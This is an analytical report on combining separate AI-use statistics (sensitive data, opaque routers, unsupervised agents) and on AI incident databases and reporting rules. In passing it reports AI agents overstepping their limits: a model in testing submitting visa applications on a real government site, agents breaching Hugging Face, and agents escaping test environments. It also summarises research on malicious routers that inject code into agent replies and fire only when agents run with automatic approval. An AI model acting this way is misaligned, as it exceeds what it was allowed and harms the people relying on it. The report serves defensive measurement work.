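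Elff, Gschwend and Johnston (2008), in *Ignoramus, Ignorabimus?*, generated thousands of random tables, kept only the totals, and calculated 95% intervals for a hidden cell, assuming their model was correct. The intervals contained the true count slightly more than half the time at best in populations of 10,000, and at most 6% of the time in populations of 10 million.

Their remedy is to treat the true shares as random draws from the flattest distribution whose average equals the model's estimate, which assumes almost nothing beyond that estimate. They tested the method on ticket-splitting in New Zealand's 1996 election, where official figures give the true rates. The true rate fell inside the 95% interval in 95.5% of districts.

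The drawback is that the intervals can be very wide. For a single share estimated at 20%, the flattest distribution of the type Elff and colleagues use gives a 95% interval from below 1% to about 63%. Their model also takes the cross-tabulation for the whole country as given and estimates only how it varies between districts, whereas the insurer is trying to find the overall cross-tabulation.

### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

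Since the figures can't show whether the assumption holds, an analyst can work out how badly it would have to fail to change the conclusion. In the four-sector example, suppose that *b* and *w* each change linearly with *X*. If *w* stays at 10% in every sector, the joint prevalence is 13.5%. It falls by about 0.3 points for each percentage point that *w* rises from sector A to sector D. If that rise exceeds 18 points, sensitive sessions are less likely than others to run unsupervised.

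The insurer can then ask people who know these sectors whether an 18-point difference is plausible. They may not agree, but they would be arguing about how firms supervise routine work, which some of them have seen.

Kuriwaki and McCartan apply the more general method, which bounds the error from an unmeasured characteristic, to their own tests. In North Carolina, omitting any one of their controls would have changed the estimated gap by less than 10 points. They could think of no missing characteristic strong enough to eliminate the gap, so they remained confident that registration is racially polarised. They were right, but overestimated the gap by more than 10 points. The estimated rate of ticket-splitting was about one percentage point, and even a weak missing characteristic could have changed it substantially.

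Judging by these two results, ecological inference on AI data may be good enough to establish that two factors cluster strongly, but it is a poor way to measure a combination that occurs in a few percent of sessions. Several of the examples here have joint prevalences of 3% or 4%, which is in the range where ticket-splitting estimates missed about half of the cases.

### Evidence that would settle the question

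Greiner and Quinn (2010), in *Exit Polling and Racial Bloc Voting*, combined an exit poll with precinct totals to estimate how racial groups vote. Totals alone don't determine how each group voted, and Greiner and Quinn note that most researchers consider individual-level data the best remedy. For AI use, a small random sample of sessions would supply such data.

In the four-sector example, a random sample of 100 sensitive sessions would include about 10 with unsupervised agents if the table is correct, and about 25 if the regression is correct. An insurer that trusted the regression only when the sample contained 18 or more such sessions would be wrong less than 4% of the time in either case.

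The insurer can also test the regression's assumption by sampling where it is most likely to fail. The regression implies that agents run unsupervised in 15.5% of non-sensitive sessions in every sector. If the insurer checked 100 such sessions in sector A and 100 in sector D, it would find about 15 unsupervised in one and about 45 in the other. That result would rule out the assumption and show that *w* varies between sectors.

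Nobody appears to have run an AI equivalent of the North Carolina test. A company that already labels every agent action, as Anthropic did for nearly a million tool calls, could add up its labels by customer, estimate the overlap from those totals alone, and compare each method's estimate with the true overlap. It could publish only the errors, without revealing anything about a customer. Repeating the test for several pairs of factors would show whether the methods tend to overestimate or underestimate the overlap in AI data, which can't be learned from election data.

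## Do separate AI statistics describe the same people, systems and period?

Fréchet bounds, statistical matching and ecological inference all assume that the separate rates describe the same population, in the same unit, at about the same time. The three hypothetical surveys met this condition because each gave a share of the same sessions, but real AI statistics usually don't meet it.

For sensitive data, the newest large survey is *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026), by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, and the security company CybSafe. For opaque intermediaries, Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 428 routers in *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026). Nobody appears to publish a general survey of how often agents run without approval, so the best figure comes from Anthropic's records of Claude Code sessions.

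| | Sensitive data | Opaque intermediary | Agent autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe | Liu and colleagues | Anthropic |
| Figure | 32% | 9 of 428, or 2.1% | About 20% for new users, over 40% for experienced ones |
| Population | Adults who use AI at work in the US, UK, India, Brazil and Singapore | Routers on sale in online shops or free in public communities | Claude Code users |
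| Unit | Person | Router | Session |
| What counts | Having shared sensitive company information with an AI tool without the employer knowing | Inserting malicious code into the model's replies | Approving all of the agent's actions automatically |
| Date | Released October 2026 | April 2026 | 2026 |
| Sampling | Survey of 5,000 adults, some of whom don't use AI | 28 bought routers and 400 free ones | The company's own usage records |
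| Publisher's interest | CybSafe sells software for managing employees' security habits | Academic research | Anthropic sells the agent |

Only the autonomy figure is a share of sessions, so no other figure can directly limit the joint prevalence. If autonomy means that the user approves everything in advance, all three factors could occur together in between 0% and a little over 40% of experienced Claude Code users' sessions. The table gives no limit for other agents.

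### People who have ever shared something

An employee who pasted one contract into a chatbot last spring counts towards the 32% the same as one who pastes in customer records every day. If each of the 32% did this in one session out of 200, and all employees had the same number of sessions, it would happen in 0.16% of sessions. If they did it in every session and had more sessions than their colleagues, it would happen in more than 32% of sessions.

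The wording also excludes any AI use the employer knows about. A hospital clerk who enters patient records into an approved assistant would answer "no", even though those records are sensitive data.

The survey's earlier editions gave 38% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. For *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-2026* (2025), CybSafe asked people whether they had "ever shared sensitive work information with AI tools" without their employer's knowledge. Among the same people, the share who have ever done this cannot fall unless some forget or become less candid. The fall to 32% therefore probably comes from different respondents or different wording.

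The respondents did change. The 2025 edition covered seven countries, and the next one dropped Germany, Australia and Mexico and added Singapore. It kept India, where 55% of employees admitted to sharing in 2025. The share of participants who used AI also grew, from 65% to 80%. If workplace use grew in step, the proportion of all participants who had shared something fell from 28% (43% of 65%) to 26% (32% of 80%). This rough calculation suggests that most of the fall from 43% to 32% could come from new AI users who haven't shared anything yet.

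Even a figure from a single edition can change meaning as people repeat it. CybSafe (2024) described the 38% as a share of workers. Rigby, in *38% of AI-Using Employees Admit to Sending Sensitive Work Data*, described it as a share of employees who use AI for work. BetaNews' *38 percent of workers share sensitive data without permission* (2024) didn't mention AI when it introduced the figure, so it reads like a statistic about careless sharing in general. The choice of denominator matters a lot. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page, 58% of employees in a 47-country study intentionally use AI at work. If that held for CybSafe's countries, 38% of AI-using employees would be 22% of all employees.

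The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) is the obvious academic alternative. KPMG, a consultancy, helped to fund the study, and a university team ran it independently. TechInformed reports that nearly half of employees surveyed admitted using AI in ways that break company policy, such as uploading sensitive information to public tools. That figure includes other violations, so it is at best an upper limit on the share whose uploads broke policy. The survey also ran from November 2024 to January 2025, before many of today's AI agents existed.

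### A share of routers

Liu and colleagues bought 28 routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated test environment, executed every command it returned and watched for attacks, according to Crosley (2026) in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code.

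All 428 are intermediaries, so the study shows how often intermediaries of a certain type misbehave, not how many sessions go through one. As with Dragos's count of routes, converting a share of routers into a share of sessions requires traffic figures.

The count of nine may also be too low. Crosley describes a router that attacked only after 50 requests, and another that attacked only when an agent seemed to be running with automatic approval on a project in one of two programming languages. The researchers would have missed any router whose trigger they never set off. A router that attacks only unsupervised agents also makes autonomy more dangerous for the agents using it than the separate figures suggest.

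The researchers also planted fake credentials in the traffic. With 17 routers, somebody used a planted key for Amazon's cloud service, and one router emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for 18 routers that abused credentials. The 18 is probably 17 plus 1, which is correct only if the router that emptied the wallet wasn't one of the 17.

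The same problem arises on a larger scale in counting all the misbehaving routers. The paid router that inserted code didn't use any planted credentials. Among the free ones, 8 inserted code, 17 used cloud keys and 1 emptied the wallet, so between 17 and 26 did at least one of these things. Including the paid router, between 18 and 27 of the 428 routers misbehaved, or 4.2% to 6.3%. Liu and colleagues could give an exact count from their records.

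### Sessions that reached a decoy

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other people's traffic passed through them. They observed 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 401 (91%) ran with automatic approval.

It would be a mistake to use 91% as the marginal prevalence of agent autonomy, because it is the share among sessions that passed through a decoy, and people who send their work through cheap or free routers may differ from other users. In the hypothetical surveys, 30% of all sessions had an opaque intermediary. If 91% of those ran unsupervised, at least 27% of all sessions would be unsupervised. But the share was only 25% in the autonomy survey, so the three figures can't describe the same population.

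A conditional share like this is useful if the figure it is multiplied by comes from the same population. For example, if 5% of Codex sessions went through such routers, and the sessions the decoys attracted were typical of these, the joint prevalence would be 5% × 91%, or about 4.6%, and calculating it would not require assuming independence.

The decoys come close to measuring all three factors together. Every session passed through an intermediary that its user didn't know about, and the traffic exposed 99 different credentials, which are sensitive data. The number of credentials doesn't show how many sessions exposed one, because one session may have exposed dozens and one credential may have appeared in many sessions. If 99 sessions had each exposed a credential, at least 99 + 401 − 440 = 60 of them would also have run unsupervised. A count of the sessions with at least one credential,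 split by approval setting, would give the joint prevalence for this unusual group.

The same research project can be counted as 428 routers, 440 sessions or 99 credentials. The OECD's AI incident monitor records it as a single event in the entry *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026).

Product audits use yet another unit, the product. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 AI assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies in October 2026 and listed the controls that each company documents. It didn't check whether the controls work as described. Like the review of 100 agent products, the audit can't show how customers set up the products they use.

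### What IBM's breach figures count

A reader might take a firm's lack of AI access controls (limits on who can use its AI systems and the data behind them) as a sign of poorly supervised AI, though it isn't one of the three factors. The best-known figures on these controls come from IBM, which sponsors a yearly study and analyses the results. For the study, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews staff at about 600 organisations that have had a data breach.

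IBM (2025) reported that 13% of these organisations had a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked AI access controls. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), the figures are about one in five and 92%.

In the latest figures, 92% of organisations that had an AI-related breach lacked access controls. These organisations make up only about 126 of the 602 in IBM's 2026 study. IBM also reports that 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the share with AI-related incidents as 21%. Together, these percentages are enough to fill in an approximate cross-tabulation of access controls and AI-related incidents.

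| Breached organisations, 2026 | AI access controls | No controls reported | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related breach | 10 | 116 | 126 |
| No AI-related breach reported | 231 | 245 | 476 |
| All | 241 | 361 | 602 |

Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% reported no controls, compared with about 51% of those without one, an odds ratio of about 11. The link may be stronger among organisations that use AI, because some of the 245 probably have no AI systems. But it may also be overstated, because an organisation that has just investigated an AI breach is more likely to notice that its controls were inadequate.

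The whole-sample share without controls, 60%, isn't a marginal for all organisations either, because the study included only organisations that had been breached. If 10% of all organisations have a breach in a given year, breached organisations without controls make up 6% of all organisations. The study doesn't cover the other 90%, so the share of all organisations that lack controls could be anywhere from 6% to 96%.

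The sampling makes it hard to generalise even about breached organisations. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) warns that margins of error don't apply to its data, because the sample wasn't scientific, and that the organisations in it probably have more mature security programmes than others. The researchers didn't test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that took part. According to Emerging Europe, the 2026 study has the same limits, and IBM sells the kind of products its findings favour.

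Comparisons between the two years also need care. Among organisations with an AI-related breach, the share without controls fell from 97% to 92%, but the share of all breached organisations with both an AI-related breach and no controls rose from 0.13 × 0.97 = 12.6% to 0.21 × 0.92 = 19.3%. In 2025, another 8% didn't know whether they had suffered an AI-related breach. If all of them had, the 2025 share with such a breach would have been 21% rather than 13%, so in principle the whole increase could come from organisations learning to recognise these breaches. Ponemon also recruits different organisations each year.

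A comparison in IBM (2026) has the same weakness. IBM reports that 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning about advanced AI's hacking abilities, compared with 64% who had planned to after a breach. The 64% is a share of the original sample of 602, but as Emerging Europe points out, the 85% is a share of only about 356 organisations that answered a follow-up survey and had heard of the new models. That is about 303 organisations, or 50% of the original sample. The plans of the 246 organisations outside the 356 are unknown, so the share of the 602 planning to spend more could be anything from 50% to 91%, and it may not have risen at all.

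### When the true figure falls outside the range

With mismatched units, Fréchet bounds can exclude the truth. Suppose that 100 firms run 10,000 AI sessions a month.

| Sessions | 20 large firms | 80 small firms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| With sensitive data | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
| With an unsupervised agent | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| With both | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

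If 20% of firms in one survey say they let agents run unsupervised, and another survey finds sensitive data in 40% of sessions, putting 20% and 40% into the formula gives a range of 0% to 20% for the joint prevalence. But if the firms that said yes run 80% of all sessions, the true joint prevalence could be 30% of sessions, even though both surveys are accurate.

The true figure can also be below the range. Suppose 90% of firms sometimes let agents run unsupervised, and 70% of sessions involve sensitive data. The formula gives a range of 60% to 70% for the two occurring together. But if those firms let agents run unsupervised in only one session out of twenty, at most 5% of sessions can involve both.

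Mistaking a share of a subgroup for a share of the whole sample has a similar effect. Combining IBM's 92% with sensitive data in 40% of sessions gives a range of 32% to 40% for how often the two occur together. Using IBM's whole-sample figure of 60% instead gives 0% to 40%. The first range is narrower only because it uses a figure for the wrong group, and even the second mixes organisations with sessions.

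### Widening the range for a mismatch

An analyst who can say how large a mismatch might be can include it in the range. To convert a share of firms into a share of sessions, the analyst needs limits on the share of sessions in which the factor is present at firms that have it, and on how many more sessions those firms run than the others.

If *p* is the share of firms with the factor, and each of them runs *R* times as many sessions as a firm without it, their share of all sessions is

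*Rp* / (*Rp* + 1 − *p*)

In the example, *p* is 20%, each large firm runs 400 sessions and each small firm runs 25, so *R* is 16 and the result is 3.2/4.0, or 80%. The next table shows how the upper end of the range depends on *R* when 40% of all sessions involve sensitive data. The lower end is zero throughout.

| Sessions per firm, relative to other firms | Share of sessions at firms that say yes | Upper end if all their sessions may be unsupervised | Upper end if at most half may be |
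|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 4 times as many | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 16 times as many | 80% | 40% | 40% |

An analyst who assumed that the ratio was at most 4 and that at most half of these firms' sessions were unsupervised would still exclude the true value of 30%. The limits therefore need to be wide or based on measurements.

When the unit is right but the population or date differs, it is enough to allow for some error in each rate. If rates of 90%, 85% and 80% could each be off by 5 percentage points for the sessions the reader cares about, the upper end of the range for all three factors occurring together rises from 80% to 85%. The lower end falls from 55% to 40% because the three 5-point errors can add up. For the hypothetical rates of 40%, 30% and 25%, the same allowance gives a range of 0% to 30%.

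The analyst has to justify the size of the allowance, and past changes in the same series can help. The sensitive-data survey's figure ranged from 32% to 43% over three editions, so an analyst who combines it with a figure from a different year might allow about 10 points in either direction. That would cover changes of the size seen so far, but not a sudden change, such as one caused by a new product that makes automatic approval the default.

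When two statistics use different definitions, one definition is often broader than the other, so the narrower figure is a minimum for the broader one. Everyone who shared sensitive information without their employer's knowledge also shared sensitive information, so the 32% is a minimum for sharing of any kind among the people surveyed, if they answered truthfully. Likewise, the figure for a broader category is a maximum for a narrower one. These limits are reliable only if both figures cover the same people.

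### What reweighting can rescue

If a survey reports separate results for groups whose true sizes are known, an analyst can recalculate the overall figure by weighting each group by its true size. In the 100-firm example, suppose the survey had asked each firm how many sessions it ran and what share of them ran unsupervised. Large firms would have answered 50% and small ones 0%. Counting every firm equally gives 10%. Weighting each firm by its sessions gives the true rate of 40%, and the possible range for joint prevalence, 0% to 40%, now includes the true value of 30%.

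The router study also reports separate rates of malicious code, 3.6% for paid routers and 2.0% for free ones. The overall rate of 2.1% is close to the free routers' rate because the researchers collected many more free routers than paid ones. If 90% of routed sessions went through paid routers, and each router within a group carried equal traffic, the share of sessions going through a malicious router would be 0.90 × 3.6% + 0.10 × 2.0%, or 3.4%. But only one paid router returned malicious code, and without it the result would be 0.2%.

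Reweighting can't produce estimates for groups that a study left out entirely. According to Crosley, the router study excluded routers that large companies run for themselves and those that are open only by invitation, and most of its sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Reweighting its results therefore can't give a figure for a European bank's gateway. IBM's data has the same problem because it leaves out organisations that weren't breached.

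Weighting also can't turn answers to "have you ever" into answers to "did you in this session", because the survey never recorded how often people did what it asked about.

IBM's data may still support a weaker conclusion, because an odds ratio doesn't change when a study includes too many cases of one kind. If organisations with other kinds of breach are as likely to have AI access controls as unbreached organisations, the odds ratio of 11 applies more widely, although the 92% and the 60% don't. If they are more careless than unbreached organisations, the comparison understates the link.

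### Common definitions and a shared sampling frame

For these statistics to be comparable, their publishers would have to draw their samples from the same list, called a sampling frame. They could, for example, use a national business register and pick firms at random, then employees within each firm, then one session from a fixed week for each employee. They would also record how many sessions each firm and employee had, so that busy users counted in proportion to their use.

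The publishers would also have to agree on definitions. They would need a list of what counts as sensitive data, including data that the employer allows people to share. They would have to decide whether an approved gateway is an opaque intermediary if its customers can't see where it sends their prompts. For autonomy, they would have to decide whether a session counts as unsupervised when the agent takes one consequential step without approval, or only when it takes every such step without approval. They would also need a rule for when one session ends and the next begins.

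If three publishers shared a frame and definitions, each could survey a different random third of the sample, and the Fréchet bounds would be valid apart from sampling error. But with that much coordination, they could ask every respondent about both data and supervision for little extra cost, and publish the cross-tabulation. They would still need technical records from the same firms and the same week to cover intermediaries, which employees often can't see.

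Publishers who won't go that far can at least include a common question, such as whether the respondent used AI at work in the past week, and report the answers by industry and country. If two surveys get very different answers for the same group, they have reached different people, and an analyst who combines their rates should widen the range. Similar answers are reassuring, but the surveys may still have reached people who treat sensitive data differently. A publisher that changes its wording can ask a random half of its respondents the old question and the other half the new one. The difference between the two halves shows how much of the next change in the trend comes from the wording.

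## What incident reports can add and what they should record

When a firm investigates a theft of customer records, it can find out whether the prompt contained those records, whether the prompt went through an unvetted reseller, and whether anybody approved what the agent did. All three answers are about the same session, so one report can record a combination that separate surveys miss. But firms investigate only the sessions that went wrong, and outsiders learn only about reported incidents.

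### Thirty incidents in a hundred

Suppose people ran a million AI sessions in a year, and a public database recorded 100 incidents, each from a different session. In 30 of them, sensitive data, an opaque intermediary and an unsupervised agent were all present.

If the joint prevalence in ordinary use is 3%, then 30,000 sessions had all three factors, and one in 1,000 of them led to a recorded incident. The other 970,000 sessions led to 70 incidents, or one in about 13,900. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of about 14.

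If the joint prevalence is 25%, the highest that the three survey rates allow, 250,000 sessions had all three factors. About one in 8,300 of those led to an incident, compared with about one in 10,700 of the others, so the risk ratio is only about 1.3.

The ratio is above 1 whenever the combination makes up a larger share of incidents than of sessions. Here it makes up 30% of recorded incidents and at most 25% of sessions, so it is over-represented among incidents however often the factors occur together. Without knowing the overlap, the analyst can't tell whether the combination is slightly or very dangerous.

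With only 100 incidents, that conclusion is shaky even before considering problems with reporting. If the combination's long-run share of incidents were 25%, 30 or more of the 100 would involve it by chance about one time in seven. With the same long-run share, 300 or more out of 1,000 would be very unlikely.

A larger database would still be biased, because some incidents are more likely to be recorded than others. If incidents with all three factors are twice as likely to be recorded as other incidents, the true risk ratio is half the ratio calculated from the records.

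| Joint prevalence in all sessions | Risk ratio from the records | True risk ratio if incidents with all three factors are twice as likely to be recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 13.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 18% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

In the last row, sessions with all three factors are safer than the rest. The surveys can't rule out that row, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A reporting advantage of about 30% would cancel a ratio of 1.3.

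### Which incidents become records

Incidents involving the combination could be over-reported or under-reported. A theft of customer records may trigger a legal duty to notify people, and newspapers are more likely to cover an agent that acted on its own than a clerk's mistake. But if an intermediary copied the data quietly, the victim may never find out.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases into 9,001 AI incidents and found that the companies providing or deploying the systems had reported fewer than 2% of them. It also compared the incidents with the risk warnings that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to things like democratic processes and the information ecosystem. These filings warn of risks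 rather than report events, but a twofold difference in reporting looks modest compared with a gap that large. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, also found that developers and users reported too little.

Selection can also distort the apparent link between the factors. Suppose sensitive data occurs in 40% of 100,000 sessions, unsupervised agents run in 25%, and the two are independent. One in 1,000 sessions with at least one of these factors leads to an incident, and sessions with neither never do. The database will hold 10 incidents with both factors, 30 with sensitive data only, and 15 with an unsupervised agent only. Agents ran unsupervised in a quarter of the incidents with sensitive data and in all of the others. A reader might conclude that firms supervise agents more closely when sensitive data is involved, although across all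 sessions they supervise agents equally often with and without it.

Comparing two databases can give a rough estimate of the total number of incidents, including those in neither. If one lists 300 incidents, another lists 200, and 60 appear in both, the first includes 30% of the second's incidents. If it also includes 30% of all incidents, there were 1,000. But this calculation assumes the two lists are independent. Databases that both rely on the news will tend to include the same prominent cases, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small.

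### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors collect published sources about an event and summarise them in one record. The main fields are a title, a date, a description, the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how editors should fill them in.

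Two of the tags come close to the factors in the hypothetical surveys. Editors can list "AI agent systems" among the systems involved and "Privacy" among the harmed interests, so one record can have both. The "AI agent systems" tag depends on whether the system carried out consequential actions in several steps, so it could also apply to an agent that asks permission for every step. The "Privacy" tag describes what was harmed, not whether the prompt contained sensitive data, so it might not apply when an agent deletes a hospital's patient files. There is no standard field for an intermediary.

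Missing tags are hard to interpret. Atherton and McGregor discourage routine "Unknown" tags, which keeps the database tidy for people searching it. But someone counting factors can't tell whether a missing tag means the sources ruled the factor out or never mentioned it. The guide also doesn't require editors to research missing system tags when they change an older record for another reason, so a rise in incidents tagged as involving agents could partly reflect newer tagging habits.

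The rules on near misses create another bias. An event counts as a near miss if something outside the system prevented the harm, but usually not if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. For example, an event can qualify if a bank employee stops a transfer to a scammer, but arguably not if an agent's own approval prompt lets a user block a theft. Incident reports would then leave out supervised sessions in which supervision worked, making supervision look less useful than it is.

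Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied a more detailed coding scheme to incidents in the database, recording how autonomously each system was operating at the time. AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* describes three levels: the system acts with no simultaneous human oversight, a person watches and can override it, or the system only makes suggestions. Two annotators classified each incident independently. An earlier edition of the scheme included both the level of autonomy and a description of the system's data inputs, so researchers could have paired the two, but a description of inputs doesn't necessarily show whether they were sensitive.

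CSET applied its harm taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, before most of today's agents existed. The incidents were spread unevenly across sectors, with 82 in information and communication and 7 in finance and insurance. The counts can't show whether banks had few incidents or kept them out of the news.

The MIT AI Risk Repository now classifies the database's incidents by type of risk and rates autonomy as part of a national-security assessment. A researcher could cross-tabulate those labels, but a type of risk, such as a privacy violation, is not the same as the type of data in a prompt.

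Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. They expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to under-represent harms inside private organisations, where much of the AI use in the hypothetical surveys takes place.

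### The OECD monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which takes in many more reports. The OECD says its software scans 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day, then sorts the incidents it finds by categories such as sector, country, severity and type of harm. Of the 9,001 incidents in the merged collection, 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor, even after the researchers removed reports in which no harm occurred or AI played no part.

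*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the monitor's information fields. None of them records how an agent was supervised, whether the input was sensitive, or who handled the prompt on its way to the model. One field links each incident to a principle for responsible AI, such as privacy or "human autonomy". Human autonomy here means people's freedom to make their own decisions, so it can't be used as a measure of agent autonomy.

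The monitor is better suited to tracking press attention. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall because journalists have turned to other topics, even if the events are just as frequent.

### From 307 incidents to four filings

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how many publicly known incidents appear in a more official record. They started with the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026 and looked for US-listed companies that had developed or deployed the systems. They had to exclude 1,082 incidents:

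| Reason for exclusion | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Could not identify the organisation with enough confidence | 400 |
| Record named only individuals or generic actors | 398 |
| Private company | 243 |
| Foreign-listed company | 26 |
| Company no longer listed | 15 |

That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, 238 of them at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft. For each incident, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the SEC from the following 12 months.

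Only four incidents, or 1.3%, were identifiable in the filings. For three more, the company disclosed a legal consequence without identifying the incident. For 278 others, the filings had general warnings about the same technology or kind of harm, but only 84 of those warnings matched both. For the remaining 22, the researchers found nothing related. The result hardly changed when they looked 24 months ahead or left out the companies with the most incidents.

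Most of these omissions were probably lawful. Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's harmful answer may not affect a large company's finances. The disclosed cases mostly involved financial losses or formal legal proceedings, including reported impacts of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. The researchers found no sign that more severe incidents were more likely to be disclosed, although seven disclosures are too few to show much.

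Somebody studying risk factors through company filings would therefore see a few expensive cases. Four cases are also too few to reveal a reporting bias. Suppose 30% of the 307 incidents had all three factors. We would expect about 1.2 of the four disclosed cases to have them if companies disclosed all incidents equally often, and only about 1.8 if companies were twice as likely to disclose incidents with all three.

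The 1.3% reporting rate covers only AI incidents that somebody had already made public and that Chincholikar and Chawla could match to a listed company. They make no claim about other incidents. If companies disclose a smaller share of the incidents that never reach the news, the overall rate is lower.

### Reporting rules in late 2026

Governments could collect better records than journalists can, because they can require companies to answer the same questions. The next table shows how the main rules cover the three factors. "Description only" means that whoever files the report could mention the factor in the written description but has no separate field for it.

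| Rules | Deadline | Sensitive data in the prompt | Opaque intermediary | Agent autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Description only | Description only | Description only |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Description only | Description only | Description only |
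| New York's RAISE Act, from the beginning of 2027 | 72 hours | Description only | Description only | Description only |
| US federal practices for training and evaluation | None in the published definitions | Description only | Description only | Description only, though the definition concerns uninstructed actions |
| OECD common reporting framework | None | Description only | Description only | Optional field |

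The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) lists four qualifying outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. For many high-risk systems, the reporting duties apply only from December 2027. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents.

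The Act doesn't list factors to record. But under Commitment 9 of its code of practice, which leading developers have signed, a company describes the chain of events and, as far as it knows, the inputs and any failed safeguards that contributed. A thorough report could therefore mention all three factors. To count them, an official would have to read every report and guess whether a factor it doesn't mention was absent or just left out. Outside researchers couldn't do this because the authorities receive the reports in private.

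California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to report critical safety incidents. The state's form covers the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The last item is useful context but doesn't show whether anyone was supervising an agent. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes that state officials said OpenAI agents' July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face didn't meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

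New York's law also calls for a date, a reason and a short description. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that the law defines an incident in essentially the same way as California's, and that no known case of an agent breaking out of its test environment clearly meets that definition. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York should base its risk criteria on autonomy, deployment context and tool use, and extend reporting across the supply chain, which would cover intermediaries as well as developers.

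The US had no clear federal law on reporting AI incidents when its rules began to change in October 2026. After Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must disclose such incidents. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force is working to a four-month timetable (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*) and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the reporting process.

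On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Actions that an adversary directed, for example through instructions planted in a web page, don't count as the primary cause.

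This distinction helps engineers find the cause of a failure, but it could put the cases that matter here into separate categories. If a malicious router inserts code into a model's reply and an unsupervised agent runs it, the adversary caused the action, so officials would probably treat it as a conventional cybersecurity incident. A count of control incidents alone would then miss many cases in which an intermediary and an unsupervised agent together caused harm. The companies would also have to record the same factors in both kinds of report. The practices do call for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agent did, which would supply much of the evidence.

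The OECD's common reporting framework is the only one of the five with a field for autonomy. Perset and colleagues selected its 29 criteria from 88 candidates. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The autonomy field is optional and has four levels, from a system that only supports a human to one that acts with no human in the loop.

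That field records the system's maximum level of autonomy, so an agent that can run unsupervised but was asking for approval when the incident occurred could count as highly autonomous. Two other optional checkboxes show whether the incident is linked to training data or to several AI systems interacting. Neither covers sensitive data in a prompt or a reseller that only passes it along. An unticked box could mean "no" or "don't know". Governments could fix these problems without replacing the framework, because it allows them to add fields or make more of them mandatory.

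### The fields a report needs

A report should record "yes", "no" or "unknown" for every factor, even if the reporter doesn't think the factor caused the harm. If firms mention an intermediary only when they blame it, the records will make intermediaries look more dangerous than they are. The next table shows how a reporter might fill in these fields for an invented theft of payroll data.

| Field | Example answer |
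|---|---|
| Date of the harmful action | 3 November 2026 |
| Date when somebody noticed it | 20 November 2026 |
| Number of sessions involved | 1 |
| Sensitive data in what the model received | Yes |
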